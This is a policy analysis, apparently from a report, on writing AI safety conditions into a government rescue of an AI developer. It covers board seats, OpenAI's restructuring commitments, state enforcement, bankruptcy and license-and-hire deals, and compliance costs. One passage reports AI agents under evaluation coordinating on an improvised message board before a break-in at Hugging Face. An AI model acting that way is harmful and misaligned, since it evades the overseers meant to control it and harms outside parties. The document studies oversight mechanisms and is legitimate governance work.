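| Observer | Whatever the observer's contract grants, often without legal advice | Nothing | Whatever that contract permits |
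| Security director | Board papers and security records | One vote, and a say in security policy | Breaches of the security agreement, which they have a duty to report |

The first two rows are identical. Unless the drafters add something, the government gets an independent director whom it happened to pick.

### Whether a government director must fail someone

Suppose the example firm is incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are. Its directors would owe the corporation and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the corporation ahead of themselves and of whoever got them the seat. Loyalty includes confidentiality, so a director can't share board secrets to serve someone else's purposes. Delaware courts do let some investors see what their director sees, if everyone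 understood that the director represented them. The government might claim the same access, but writing it into the rescue agreement would be safer than suing for it.

These duties support an argument against government directors:

1. A director must serve the corporation.
2. The government appointed this director to serve public safety.
3. The corporation's interests and public safety can diverge.
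4. When they do, the director must fail one of them.

The first premise is right, but it leaves directors a lot of discretion. They can turn down a profitable release because they think it would hurt the company later. They can't knowingly have the company break the law, even if doing so would be profitable. If a statute requires the firm to report a danger, a director who insists on reporting it serves both the firm and the public. A duty that exists only in a contract is weaker, because a board may decide that damages cost less than compliance.

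The second premise is mistaken because a director's duty doesn't depend on why they were appointed. An investment fund appoints a director because it wants a return, but that director must still serve the whole company. Likewise, the government could appoint an experienced security engineer, give them no instructions and hope they use good judgment.

The premise is harder to dismiss if the director is a serving official, who also has duties to the government. Paul Christiano, an adviser at the government's testing center, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September 2026. OpenAI's side chose him, so he isn't a government director, but he has a similar conflict. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government job he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. That deals with the conflict, but the testing center, which can't easily spare him, loses his help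 with every developer's models. Under a rescue agreement, the government should look for directors who don't work for it.

A catastrophe would ruin the company too, so a loyal director would often try to prevent it anyway. The third premise still holds, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, and so their interests diverge from the public's, most sharply for the largest accidents. Suppose an early release would earn the example firm $2 billion and add a 3 percent chance of an accident that costs other people $200 billion. The expected harm is $6 billion. If the firm's shares are worth $40 billion, its shareholders' expected loss is at most $1.2 billion, so they profit from the release on average.

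The conclusion therefore holds for some decisions, as long as the director has the default duty under Delaware law. The firm's charter can change that duty.

### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object when it wanted to restructure that company to raise money more easily. They used this leverage much as a government rescuing a company would, although they weren't lending anything.

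OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider interests other than its shareholders'. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* explains that the board decides how to weigh those interests. The change gives directors more freedom to put safety first but doesn't require them to.

OpenAI's charter goes further by requiring directors to consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. The memorandum bases this rule on a section of Delaware law that lets a charter change how a board runs a company.

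The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can observe all its meetings and those of its committees, and he receives any safety information its directors get.

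The two attorneys general changed the duty of every director rather than appointing any themselves. This makes more difference than adding one director with a different duty. If the example firm's charter required only the government director to put safety first, the other nine could lawfully keep outvoting that director for the sake of profit.

A rule like OpenAI's needs a list of the decisions it covers. Suppose the example firm's board halves the $400 million security budget. The directors might call this a financial decision and weigh the savings, although it plainly affects security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". A rescued firm's charter could apply the rule to any decision on testing, model weights, incident reports, the safety framework or the budgets for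 them.

### How the terms have worked

Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its power. One told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence to the contrary. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked twice for models to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused delays many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

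Kolter did not say in his testimony when this happened or why. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, in 2025 he refused to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, citing confidentiality. The number became public only through a lawsuit. OpenAI also did not mention the committee in *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of how it delayed its GPT-6 Astra model and then judged it safe enough to release, so readers can't tell whether the committee approved that decision.

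The break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test. OpenAI's staff noticed AI agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", and the attack followed in July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI (2026) put its review of the incident under the committee's oversight, but this came too late for the committee to stop the attack.

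The committee may also lack the means to find such problems itself. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Besides Kolter, the agreements required a second director who serves only the nonprofit. Christiano filled that seat about six weeks before the deadline, which brought the total to two of 11 directors, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's review.

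Directors who count as independent can also have business ties to the company. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the board decide who qualifies. Two recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. That doesn't prove either man is biased, but a rescue agreement could let someone outside the company decide which directors are independent.

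### How the attorneys general can enforce the terms

OpenAI can't withdraw from the California memorandum on its own, because ending it takes the written consent of both sides. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or weakens its own right to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto.

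Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to. A year later her office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No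 court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California could have brought those claims against a company that had never signed a memorandum. The memorandum might still help as evidence of what OpenAI promised, but its value as a contract is untested.

The California attorney general's rights to information from OpenAI already look weak. Senior OpenAI staff must meet Rob Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must provide "timely information about its operations and progress". Yet his office resorted to subpoenas, and its complaint says OpenAI answered them with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A rescue agreement should name the records the firm must hand over, such as committee minutes and internal incident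 reports, to avoid disputes over what counts as timely information.

### A weakness the board votes to keep secret

In month 18, the example firm's security chief tells the board that several contractors' accounts can copy the model weights. The repair will take six weeks. Nobody appears to have copied them, so the duty to report an incident within 72 hours doesn't apply. The firm is negotiating with the banks that will refinance its loan in month 24, and bad news could make them withdraw. The board votes nine to one to tell no outsiders, with the government director opposed.

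Announcing an unfixed weakness would help thieves, so the majority has a reasonable argument for keeping it from the public. But a confidential report to the government would carry much less risk.

A government director with only the ordinary duties has few options. They can have their dissent recorded in the minutes, press for a faster repair and ask for independent legal advice. If they tell officials about the problem, the firm may sue them for breach of confidence. Whistleblower laws might not help, because many protect only employees. They could resign, and if the firm's shares trade publicly, securities rules require it to disclose a resignation over a disagreement of this kind. But the government would then have an empty board seat and only a vague announcement of the reason. An independent director has the same options and less reason to consider telling officials.

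Attending board meetings does not by itself give an observer a duty of loyalty to the firm. If the observer's contract permits sharing information with the government, the observer can report the weakness the same day. However, such contracts often let the board exclude the observer from sensitive discussions, and the chair would probably exclude the observer from this one.

A security director would have the clearest obligation. If the security agreement covers the model weights, a control failure of this kind breaches it, and the director has to report the failure whatever the board decides. A mission rule like OpenAI's would also help, because directors who hid the failure to protect the refinancing would violate their own duty. But they could say they kept it secret to avoid attracting thieves, and a court might believe them.

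The example firm's government director should therefore have the same duty to report as a security director. The charter could say: "Any director may report to the compliance monitor any fact that bears on a safety condition. No board vote or duty of confidentiality prevents this." The government director would have to report such a fact within 24 hours. Investors would accept the rule when they bought their shares, so the director would betray nobody by following it. The monitor would keep the report from the public until the firm had repaired the reported weakness.

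Managers might respond by telling the board less. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and directors can't report information they don't receive. The security chief should have to send every report on the weights to the monitor and the board at the same time, or to the monitor alone if managers object.

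### One vote among ten

If a decision needs six votes out of ten, the government director's vote changes the outcome only when exactly five of the other nine directors are in favor. If each of the nine supports management 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, that happens in about 0.7 percent of votes. Real directors talk to each other before voting, so a government director is more likely to affect a decision by persuading colleagues than by casting the deciding vote.

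Directors need information to persuade a board, and a board can bypass a director it distrusts by giving a decision to a committee of three others. The agreement should give government-appointed directors the same right Kolter has to attend every committee meeting and see every safety paper.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that control over an AI system requires people with the information, authority, independence and time to stop it. A lone director lacks that authority, even with full information. The charter could give the government director some authority by allowing them to suspend a listed decision for ten days and refer it to the holder of the golden share. The delay would burden the firm far less than a permanent veto, and the holder, who has to publish reasons, would make the final decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that a power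 to stop a system is unproven until someone has used or tested it, so the firm should rehearse a suspension once a year.

### Keeping the seat after repayment

If the government's right to choose a director appears only in the loan agreement, it will usually end when the loan does. Even before then, the other shareholders might be able to vote the director out. A charter that attaches the seat to the golden share can avoid both problems. Under Delaware law, when a charter lets one class of shares elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause.

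OpenAI's nonprofit holds its power through a special class of shares called Class N. It keeps control only while it holds them, and its own board may decide to give them up. A government could also give up its special share under an administration friendlier to the company, so the law that funds the rescue should forbid this until the safety duties end.

Officials also need some distance from the choice of director, or they may reward a political ally. The rescue of AIG provides a precedent. In January 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York created a trust to hold the government's stake, which carried nearly 80 percent of the votes in the insurer. Three trustees held the stake for the Treasury's benefit and could vote on who sat on AIG's board. They could not run the company, and the directors they elected owed AIG the same duties as any other director. The trust ended in January 2011,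 when the Treasury took the shares directly.

The three trustees proposed for the example firm's golden share could also choose its government director. AIG's trustees acted for the Treasury's financial benefit, which gave them a reason to protect the share price, so this trust would need a different purpose. The trustees should choose someone who has run security or testing at a large organization and could therefore tell when a repair is taking much longer than it should. The director's term should be fixed and run past month 24.

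## Keeping conditions in force after repayment, sale or bankruptcy

A government director whose term runs past month 24 is useful only if the firm still has safety duties then. A duty can end or weaken if the firm repays the loan, its shareholders sell their shares, it sells its assets, it goes bankrupt, or officials release it from the duty. The table compares eight legal forms a duty could take, assuming ordinary wording except where noted. An operating license, such as Jayapal's proposed federal charter, is government permission to build or sell frontier models. No federal agency issues one yet.

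| Legal form | Repayment | Sale of shares | Sale of assets | Bankruptcy | A government willing to waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan term | Ends | Survives while the firm owes money | Stays with the seller | Becomes a claim for money | Ends if both sides agree |
| Separate contract with its own end date | Survives | Survives | Stays with the seller unless the buyer signs | Usually becomes a claim for money | Ends if both sides agree |
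| Charter provision | Survives | Survives until the new owners amend it | Stays with the seller | A reorganization plan can rewrite it | Survives only if someone else must consent to changes |
| Golden share | Survives | Survives | Can block the sale but doesn't bind the buyer | A reorganization plan can cancel it | Ends unless an independent trust holds it |
| Security interest in the weights | Ends unless it also secures the safety duties | Survives | Follows the weights | Usually becomes a claim on the sale price | Ends when officials release it |
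| Agency order | Survives | Survives | Sometimes binds a buyer that knew of it | Mostly survives, except for debts | Ends when the agency sets it aside |
| Operating license | Survives | Survives, perhaps after a review | The buyer needs its own | Survives | The agency can relax it within the statute |
| Statute | Survives | Survives | Survives if it covers whoever holds the weights | Survives | Officials can stop enforcing it but can't repeal it |

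Officials in a hurry would probably choose a loan term, which is the weakest of the eight.

### Repayment and survival clauses

Contract duties normally end with the contract. The Supreme Court stated this rule for labor agreements in *Litton Financial Printing v. NLRB* (1991), but accepted that the parties can agree otherwise. They can do so with a survival clause, which lists the duties that continue after the rest of the contract ends.

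The word "survive" can mean that the firm must keep performing a duty, or only that the government can still sue over an old breach. In *GRT v. Marathon* (2011), a Delaware court held that a clause making a company's assurances survive for one year set a one-year deadline for suing over them. If the example firm's duties "survive for 36 months after repayment", its lawyers might argue that the government has only days to sue over a breach late in month 59. The agreement should therefore state separately how long each duty lasts and how long anyone has to sue. Federal law normally gives the government six years to sue on a contract.

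A security interest, or lien, lets a lender seize and sell an asset if the borrower defaults. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law behind most state rules on secured loans, a lien can secure a promise to act as well as a debt. If the lien on the example firm's weights secured only the loan, the government would have to release it in month 24. A lien that also secured the safety duties could remain in place, but the banks refinancing $30 billion would want the first claim on the firm's most valuable asset. The lien would also be awkward to enforce, because lenders normally do so by selling the asset, which here would be a dangerous model.

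### Selling the shares or the assets

A firm keeps its contracts when investors sell their shares, because it remains the same legal person. In a merger, section 259 of Delaware's corporation law passes every debt and duty to the surviving company. But the new owner may care less about safety, and a clause that forbids the firm to assign its contract doesn't prevent the sale. In *Meso Scale v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that a takeover in which the acquired company survived had not assigned its contracts. The agreement therefore needs a change-of-control clause, which requires consent when the owner changes. The example firm's golden share already requires this, but the contract should repeat it in case the share disappears.

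A company that buys another's assets generally does not take on the seller's duties. California's Supreme Court listed the usual exceptions in *Ray v. Alad* (1977). The buyer takes on the duties if it agrees to, if the deal amounts to a merger, if the buyer is the seller under a new name, or if the sale is meant to cheat creditors. A rival that pays a fair price for the example firm's weights fits none of these exceptions.

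Many contracts say that they bind "successors and assigns", but those words can't bind an asset buyer that never signed. A better clause forbids the firm to hand over the weights until the recipient has signed an agreement to take on the safety duties. If the government learns in time that the firm plans a transfer without that agreement, it can ask a court to block the transfer. An agency order can sometimes bind a buyer that never signed. In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), the Supreme Court let a labor agency order a buyer to remedy the seller's violation because the buyer had known about it.

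Even a statute can fail to cover a company that buys a model. California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a frontier model or started to train one, so a buyer that only runs the model may not be covered. A federal law should cover anyone who holds a frontier model's weights.

### Bankruptcy

A bankrupt company can sell its assets without the duty attached, or it can stop performing the contract that contains the duty.

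Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows a sale "free and clear" of other people's interests in the property if it meets one of five conditions, including that the holder of the interest consents or that a court could make the holder accept money instead. Courts have read "interest" broadly. In *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let American Airlines buy TWA's assets free of employees' discrimination claims and of travel vouchers that TWA owed flight attendants under a settlement. The government's rescue of General Motors in 2009 also used a section 363 sale. At the new company's request, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York later enforced the sale order against the State of Texas (*Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting the Motion of General Motors LLC*).

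The government could argue that money can't replace a safety duty. In *Gouveia v. Tazbir* (1994), another appeals court refused to let a trustee sell a plot of land free of neighborhood building restrictions, because the neighbors were entitled to more than compensation. But such restrictions have long attached to the land by law, and there is no settled equivalent for model weights. Lawyers also still disagree about what "any interest" covers. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) describes a dispute over whether it includes a buyer's duties under labor law.

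Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company reject a continuing contract, one under which both sides still have significant duties. The Supreme Court held in *Mission Product v. Tempnology* (2019) that rejection breaches the contract but doesn't undo it. The government could therefore claim damages, but it would be paid alongside other unsecured creditors. If the agreed damages were $1 billion and those creditors got 10 cents on the dollar, the government would collect $100 million and wouldn't get the promised testing. Even if the contract didn't count as continuing, the company could stop performing and leave the government with much the same claim.

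The ruling in *Mission Product* also let a customer keep using trademarks it had licensed from the bankrupt company, and section 365(n) protects licenses of patents, copyrights and trade secrets. A rival that had licensed the example firm's weights could probably keep using them after the firm stopped performing its safety duties.

A company in bankruptcy that wants to keep a contract must keep all of it, as the Supreme Court noted in *NLRB v. Bildisco* (1984). Suppose one contract contains both the safety duties and a government promise to buy $2 billion of the company's services a year. Whoever buys the business and wants that revenue would have to accept the duties.

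Duties under public law are harder to escape. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court let a bankrupt polluter escape a cleanup order that had turned into a demand for money, but said that anyone in possession of the site must still obey Ohio's environmental laws. Bankruptcy can also limit the government's power to revoke a license. In *FCC v. NextWave* (2003), the Court held that the FCC, which was also a creditor, could not cancel a bankrupt company's licenses for missing its payments. A rescuer that licensed the example firm could still revoke the license for unsafe conduct, but not because of the debt.

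A golden share gives less protection in bankruptcy than it appears to. A judge can approve a section 363 sale without a shareholder vote. In *Intervention Energy* (2016), a Delaware bankruptcy judge also refused to let a creditor use a golden share to stop a company from filing.

### The Character.AI sale

Character.AI, which lets users talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A new company, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction for the platform and its AI models with a bid including $24.7 million in cash (CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). Disney is to pay $20 million for a permanent license to some of the technology.

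In Character.AI's bankruptcy, attorneys general from dozens of states set nine conditions for protecting users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page draft contract for bidders. Alaska's acting attorney general warned that Character.AI's limits on what minors could do on the platform were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*.

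The states argue that section 959(b) of the federal judicial code requires a bankrupt company to keep following state law in managing its property (Athrappully, 2026, *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*). They have had some success, as Character.AI says no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The judge has not yet decided whether to approve the sales. On December 3, the states and a court-appointed privacy ombudsman asked to delay the sale hearing by seven days (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

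The ombudsman's role comes from a special privacy rule that Congress passed in 2005. A bankrupt company can't sell personal data in violation of its privacy policy unless a judge approves the sale after appointing an ombudsman. It can also help if a company has promised customers that its privacy terms will apply to any buyer. 23andMe, a DNA-testing company, had made that promise in every version of its privacy statement since 2007, as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted when the company went bankrupt. The eventual buyer agreed to honor the policy.

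No similar rule covers promises about AI safety. Congress could add a version of the privacy rule to the law that funds a rescue, requiring a judge to hear from a safety examiner before a bankrupt developer sells the weights of a dangerous model.

### License-and-hire deals

A rival can get most of what it wants from an AI developer without buying the developer's shares or assets. In a license-and-hire deal, the rival pays for a nonexclusive license to the technology and hires the people who built it. The developer keeps its name and its duties but may be what Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector* calls "effectively a shell company".

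In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia made such a deal with Poolside, which develops AI for programming. Nvidia is paying $6 billion for a license and hiring 109 of Poolside's staff, and a letter about the deal says it is not an acquisition, according to *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia also invested $1 billion in Poolside, which is to remain independent. Poolside's existing investors will receive a payout from Nvidia's money, according to *Nvidia Reportedly Strikes $7B Licensing And Investment Deal With AI Startup Poolside* (Asianet Newsable). Such a deal can therefore move both cash and staff out of a company.

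Google hired Character.AI's founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). Disney then agreed to hire at least 60 employees, most of those who remained. States objected that Disney would get the technology and the staff while the bankrupt company kept the legal responsibilities, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*.

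The FTC said in January 2026 that it was examining whether companies use talent acquisition deals to avoid merger review. Regulators had not undone any of these deals by then, according to CNA's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*. David Wong argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that skilled staff may be an asset, so hiring them could count as an acquisition under antitrust law (National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*). Even if courts agreed, the FTC would check for harm to competition, not whether the safety duties had moved with the staff.

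### The example firm in year four

Suppose a rival licenses the example firm's model instead of buying the firm. In month 42, the rival pays $15 billion for a permanent, nonexclusive license to the weights of the 80-point model and hires 250 of the firm's 300 researchers. The firm pays most of the money to its shareholders. It repaid the federal loan in month 24, but a survival clause keeps its safety duties in force until month 60. The loan agreement doesn't mention licenses.

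| Duty or right | At the firm | At the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the weights at SL3 | Continues for the firm's own copy | Disappears |
| Testing new models | Continues, but few researchers remain to build any | Disappears, even for a successor built by the same people |
| Reporting incidents | Continues for services the firm still runs | Only what state law requires |
| Reserving 5 percent of compute for safety | Continues, on a much smaller total | Disappears |
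| Protecting employees who report breaches | Covers the 50 researchers who stayed | Disappears for the 250 who left |
| Lien on the weights, if it outlasted the loan | Continues | Probably follows the licensed copy |

If the firm's compute shrinks from 100 units to 4, its safety reserve falls from 5 units to 0.2 without the firm breaching its conditions. The firm still has a full copy of a dangerous model, and if its security staff have left, that copy may now be easier to steal than the rival's.

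Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the lien on the weights generally continues when the company sells or licenses them. An exception protects customers who take a nonexclusive license in the ordinary course of business, but a $15 billion deal that empties the company probably doesn't qualify. The rival could therefore lose its license if the government seized and sold the weights, but the lien wouldn't require the rival to do any testing.

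The golden share described earlier would cover this deal, because the firm needs the holder's consent to license the weights of any model above a danger threshold. The share's veto over a change of control would not apply, since nobody has bought the firm. The holder could consent on condition that the rival agree in writing to the duties for this model and any model built from its weights. The rival might object that a single purchase would bring federal testers into its own laboratory. It would, but the rival could decline the deal.

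It could also hire the 250 researchers without taking a license. Dick (2026) observes in *Character.AI Ch. 11 Tests New Model For Preserving AI Value* that much of an AI company's value can lie in unfinished technology and the employees who know how to develop it. The researchers couldn't lawfully take the firm's trade secrets, but they could build a similar model from general knowledge. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and a rescue agreement shouldn't try to tie people to a failing company. Only an industry-wide law would apply to the model they built next.

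### Who else could enforce the duties

A company's duties will last through an administration friendly to it only if someone outside that administration can enforce them. Officials can amend a contract, as they did with Intel, and they can ignore a breach of a statute. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce.

The agreement could name a private organization, such as a safety research group, to enforce the conditions, but it must say explicitly that the organization can sue. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped a county from suing drugmakers for overcharging its clinics, although the federal pricing agreements existed to benefit such clinics. Federal courts also require a plaintiff to show concrete harm, which a research group might struggle to do. The group might also avoid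 suing because it hopes for a grant from the firm, or sue over trivial breaches to attract donors.

State attorneys general have been more persistent. A bipartisan group of states filed its first notice in the Character.AI case two days after the bankruptcy began (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*). The federal bankruptcy watchdog dropped its objection to the first bidder for the platform once the bidder named its backer, while the states went on opposing the sale of user data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). However, the states were relying on their own privacy and chatbot laws. To enforce a rescue condition, they would have to sign the agreement or have a state law that imposes the same requirement.

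An independent trust could have enforcing the conditions as its only job. Land trusts similarly enforce conservation easements, which limit building on a piece of land and bind later owners. The trust that holds the example firm's golden share could also sign the agreement and receive $50 million, about 0.17 percent of the loan, for legal costs on signing day. The trustees are unelected, but a judge would still have to agree that the firm had broken its promise.

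The best arrangement probably uses both a trust and several states. The trustees would have time to follow one company closely, and the states would be harder to pressure than three trustees.

### Duties that outlive their reasons

A duty that nobody can easily waive may last too long. In 2018 the Justice Department began reviewing nearly 1,300 old antitrust judgments that had no end date. Some had restricted how film studios dealt with cinemas since the late 1940s. A court didn't end them until 2020, long after television and streaming had changed the business.

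A fixed term is the simplest protection because everyone knows when the duty ends, but the end date is a guess about how long the duty will be needed. If anyone can download a model that scores 70 on the hacking test by month 36, the example firm must still spend money guarding its 65-point model for another 24 months, although a thief would gain nothing from it. The firm can also finish a dangerous model in month 59 and avoid the duty by waiting until month 61 to release it.

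A review date lets officials look at the evidence before they decide whether to keep a duty in force. The important term is what happens if they do nothing. If the duty lapses unless they renew it, an administration that is distracted or friendly to the firm can end it by failing to act, whereas if it continues until they end it, the firm must keep complying while they delay.

A capability threshold ends a duty based on AI progress instead of a fixed date. For example, the firm could stop guarding a model once an equally capable one is freely available. In month 36, it could stop guarding its 65-point model but not its 80-point one. Equal capability is hard to measure, since two models might score the same on a test and still perform differently in real attacks. The testers should compare the firm's model with the free one on several tasks before the duty ends.

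The same threshold should not end the duties to test models and report incidents. The world is more dangerous once anyone can download a 70-point hacking model, and officials would still want to know if the firm's agents had broken into a bank. These duties are better suited to a fixed term with one review, leaving the threshold, with a final date, for the duty to guard weights.

### A model set of clauses

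These clauses combine these measures for the example firm. A bankruptcy judge might not enforce the sixth clause, so Congress should repeat it in the law that funds the rescue.

1. The duties on testing, weight security, incident reports and the safety framework last until five years after signing, even if the firm repays or refinances the loan. Anyone entitled to enforce them may sue within six years of a breach.
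2. If the firm starts training a model before the end date, the testing duty covers that model for one more year.
3. The firm will not sell, license or hand over the weights of a model above a danger threshold until the recipient has signed the duties on testing, security and incident reports. The recipient accepts them for that model and any model it builds from those weights, and must demand the same from anyone it passes them to.
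4. Nobody may acquire 25 percent of the votes or most of the assets without written consent from the holder of the golden share.
5. If one company hires a third of the firm's researchers within six months, the firm will tell the monitor within five days. If it can no longer guard its weights at SL3, it will delete them or move them to a custodian the monitor approves within 30 days. It will pay nothing to shareholders until it has set aside enough money to perform its remaining duties.
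6. If the firm files for bankruptcy, it will notify the federal government, the trust and the listed states the same day. It will ask the judge to make any buyer of the weights accept these duties.
7. The government's promises to buy from the firm and the firm's safety duties are one agreement. Nobody can take over the sales without the duties.
8. The federal government, each listed state and the trust may enforce the duties separately.
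9. No amendment or waiver takes effect until the trust and a majority of the listed states have agreed in writing and the public has had 30 days to read it.
10. The duty to guard a model's weights ends early if the testers confirm in writing that an equally capable model is freely available. In month 36 the government and the trust will review the other duties and publish their reasons for any change. If they don't agree on a change, the duties continue until the end date.

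## When safety conditions slow the firm's recovery

Safety conditions that survive repayment, a sale or bankruptcy also cost the firm money for longer. The main objection to attaching them to a rescue has four steps:

1. The government rescues the firm to restore it to health.
2. Safety conditions reduce the firm's earnings.
3. Lower earnings make a second failure more likely.
4. The conditions therefore defeat the rescue.

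A government may rescue an AI developer to protect the firm's creditors, keep its models running for hospitals and public agencies, or avoid a hurried sale of dangerous model weights. Each of these goals requires the firm to survive, but not to grow as fast as possible. Safety conditions that slow the firm's recovery therefore defeat these goals only if they cost enough to push it back into default.

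### What each condition costs

The table uses the example firm's figures from earlier sections, many of them assumptions.

| Condition | Direct cost per year | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A few employees | Small, unless customers object to the long storage of logs |
| Compliance monitor | $20 million | None |
| Government director and golden share | Little | Can hold up a merger or a license |
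| Outside testing | About $4 million for four models | Delays releases |
| Weight security | Part of a $400 million security budget | Can delay training |
| Safety compute | Up to $500 million | Slows new models if it comes from capability research |
| Safety framework | Little | Blocks a dangerous model until its safeguards work |

The monitor, the testing and the safety compute cost at most $524 million a year, or 2.6 percent of revenue. The extra cost is probably lower, because the firm would do some safety research anyway.

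Stricter enforcement against misuse could cost more. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them. For the example firm, the same share would be $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year. If a framework made the firm cut off suspicious customers immediately, it could lose some of that revenue.

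Other conditions might help the firm's finances. A hospital may prefer an AI agent that outsiders have tested, and a bank may charge less interest if the firm's most valuable asset is hard to steal. If good security lowered the interest rate on $30 billion of debt by half a percentage point, the firm would save $150 million a year. Insurers might also offer better terms, but only for limited losses. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). There is little evidence for any of these benefits, so a rescue plan shouldn't count on them.

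### The cost of a delay

Suppose the example firm releases four models a year, each release is delayed, and each delay costs it 2 percent of its annual revenue. It would then lose 4 × 0.02 × $20 billion, or $1.6 billion a year. That is almost as much as the yearly interest on its $30 billion loan, which is $1.8 billion at 6 percent.

These figures are all assumptions, and the result depends on some of them more than others.

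| Assumption changed | Yearly cost of delays | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Each delay costs 0.5 percent of revenue | $0.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Each delay costs 5 percent of revenue | $4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Six releases a year | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Interest at 8.5 percent | $1.6 billion | $2.55 billion |

The cost of each delay matters most, because it has no good public measurement and could plausibly be several times higher or lower. The interest rate is easier to check. Anthropic's junior debt seems to trade at around 8.5 percent, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* in the newsletter thezvi. A recently rescued firm would probably pay private lenders at least as much, so 6 percent makes sense only as a government rate.

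A 30-day delay lasts about 8 percent of a year. For the firm to lose 2 percent of its annual revenue in that time, its sales would have to fall about a quarter below normal. That could happen if a rival released a better model in the same month. If customers kept using the old model, the loss might be close to zero.

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers evidently adopt new models quickly. But the figure doesn't show that they would leave if a model were released a month late, since they could still use its predecessor.

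Most of any lost revenue would be lost profit, because an AI developer can't easily cut its largest expense, computing. Anthropic must make many of its computing payments even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

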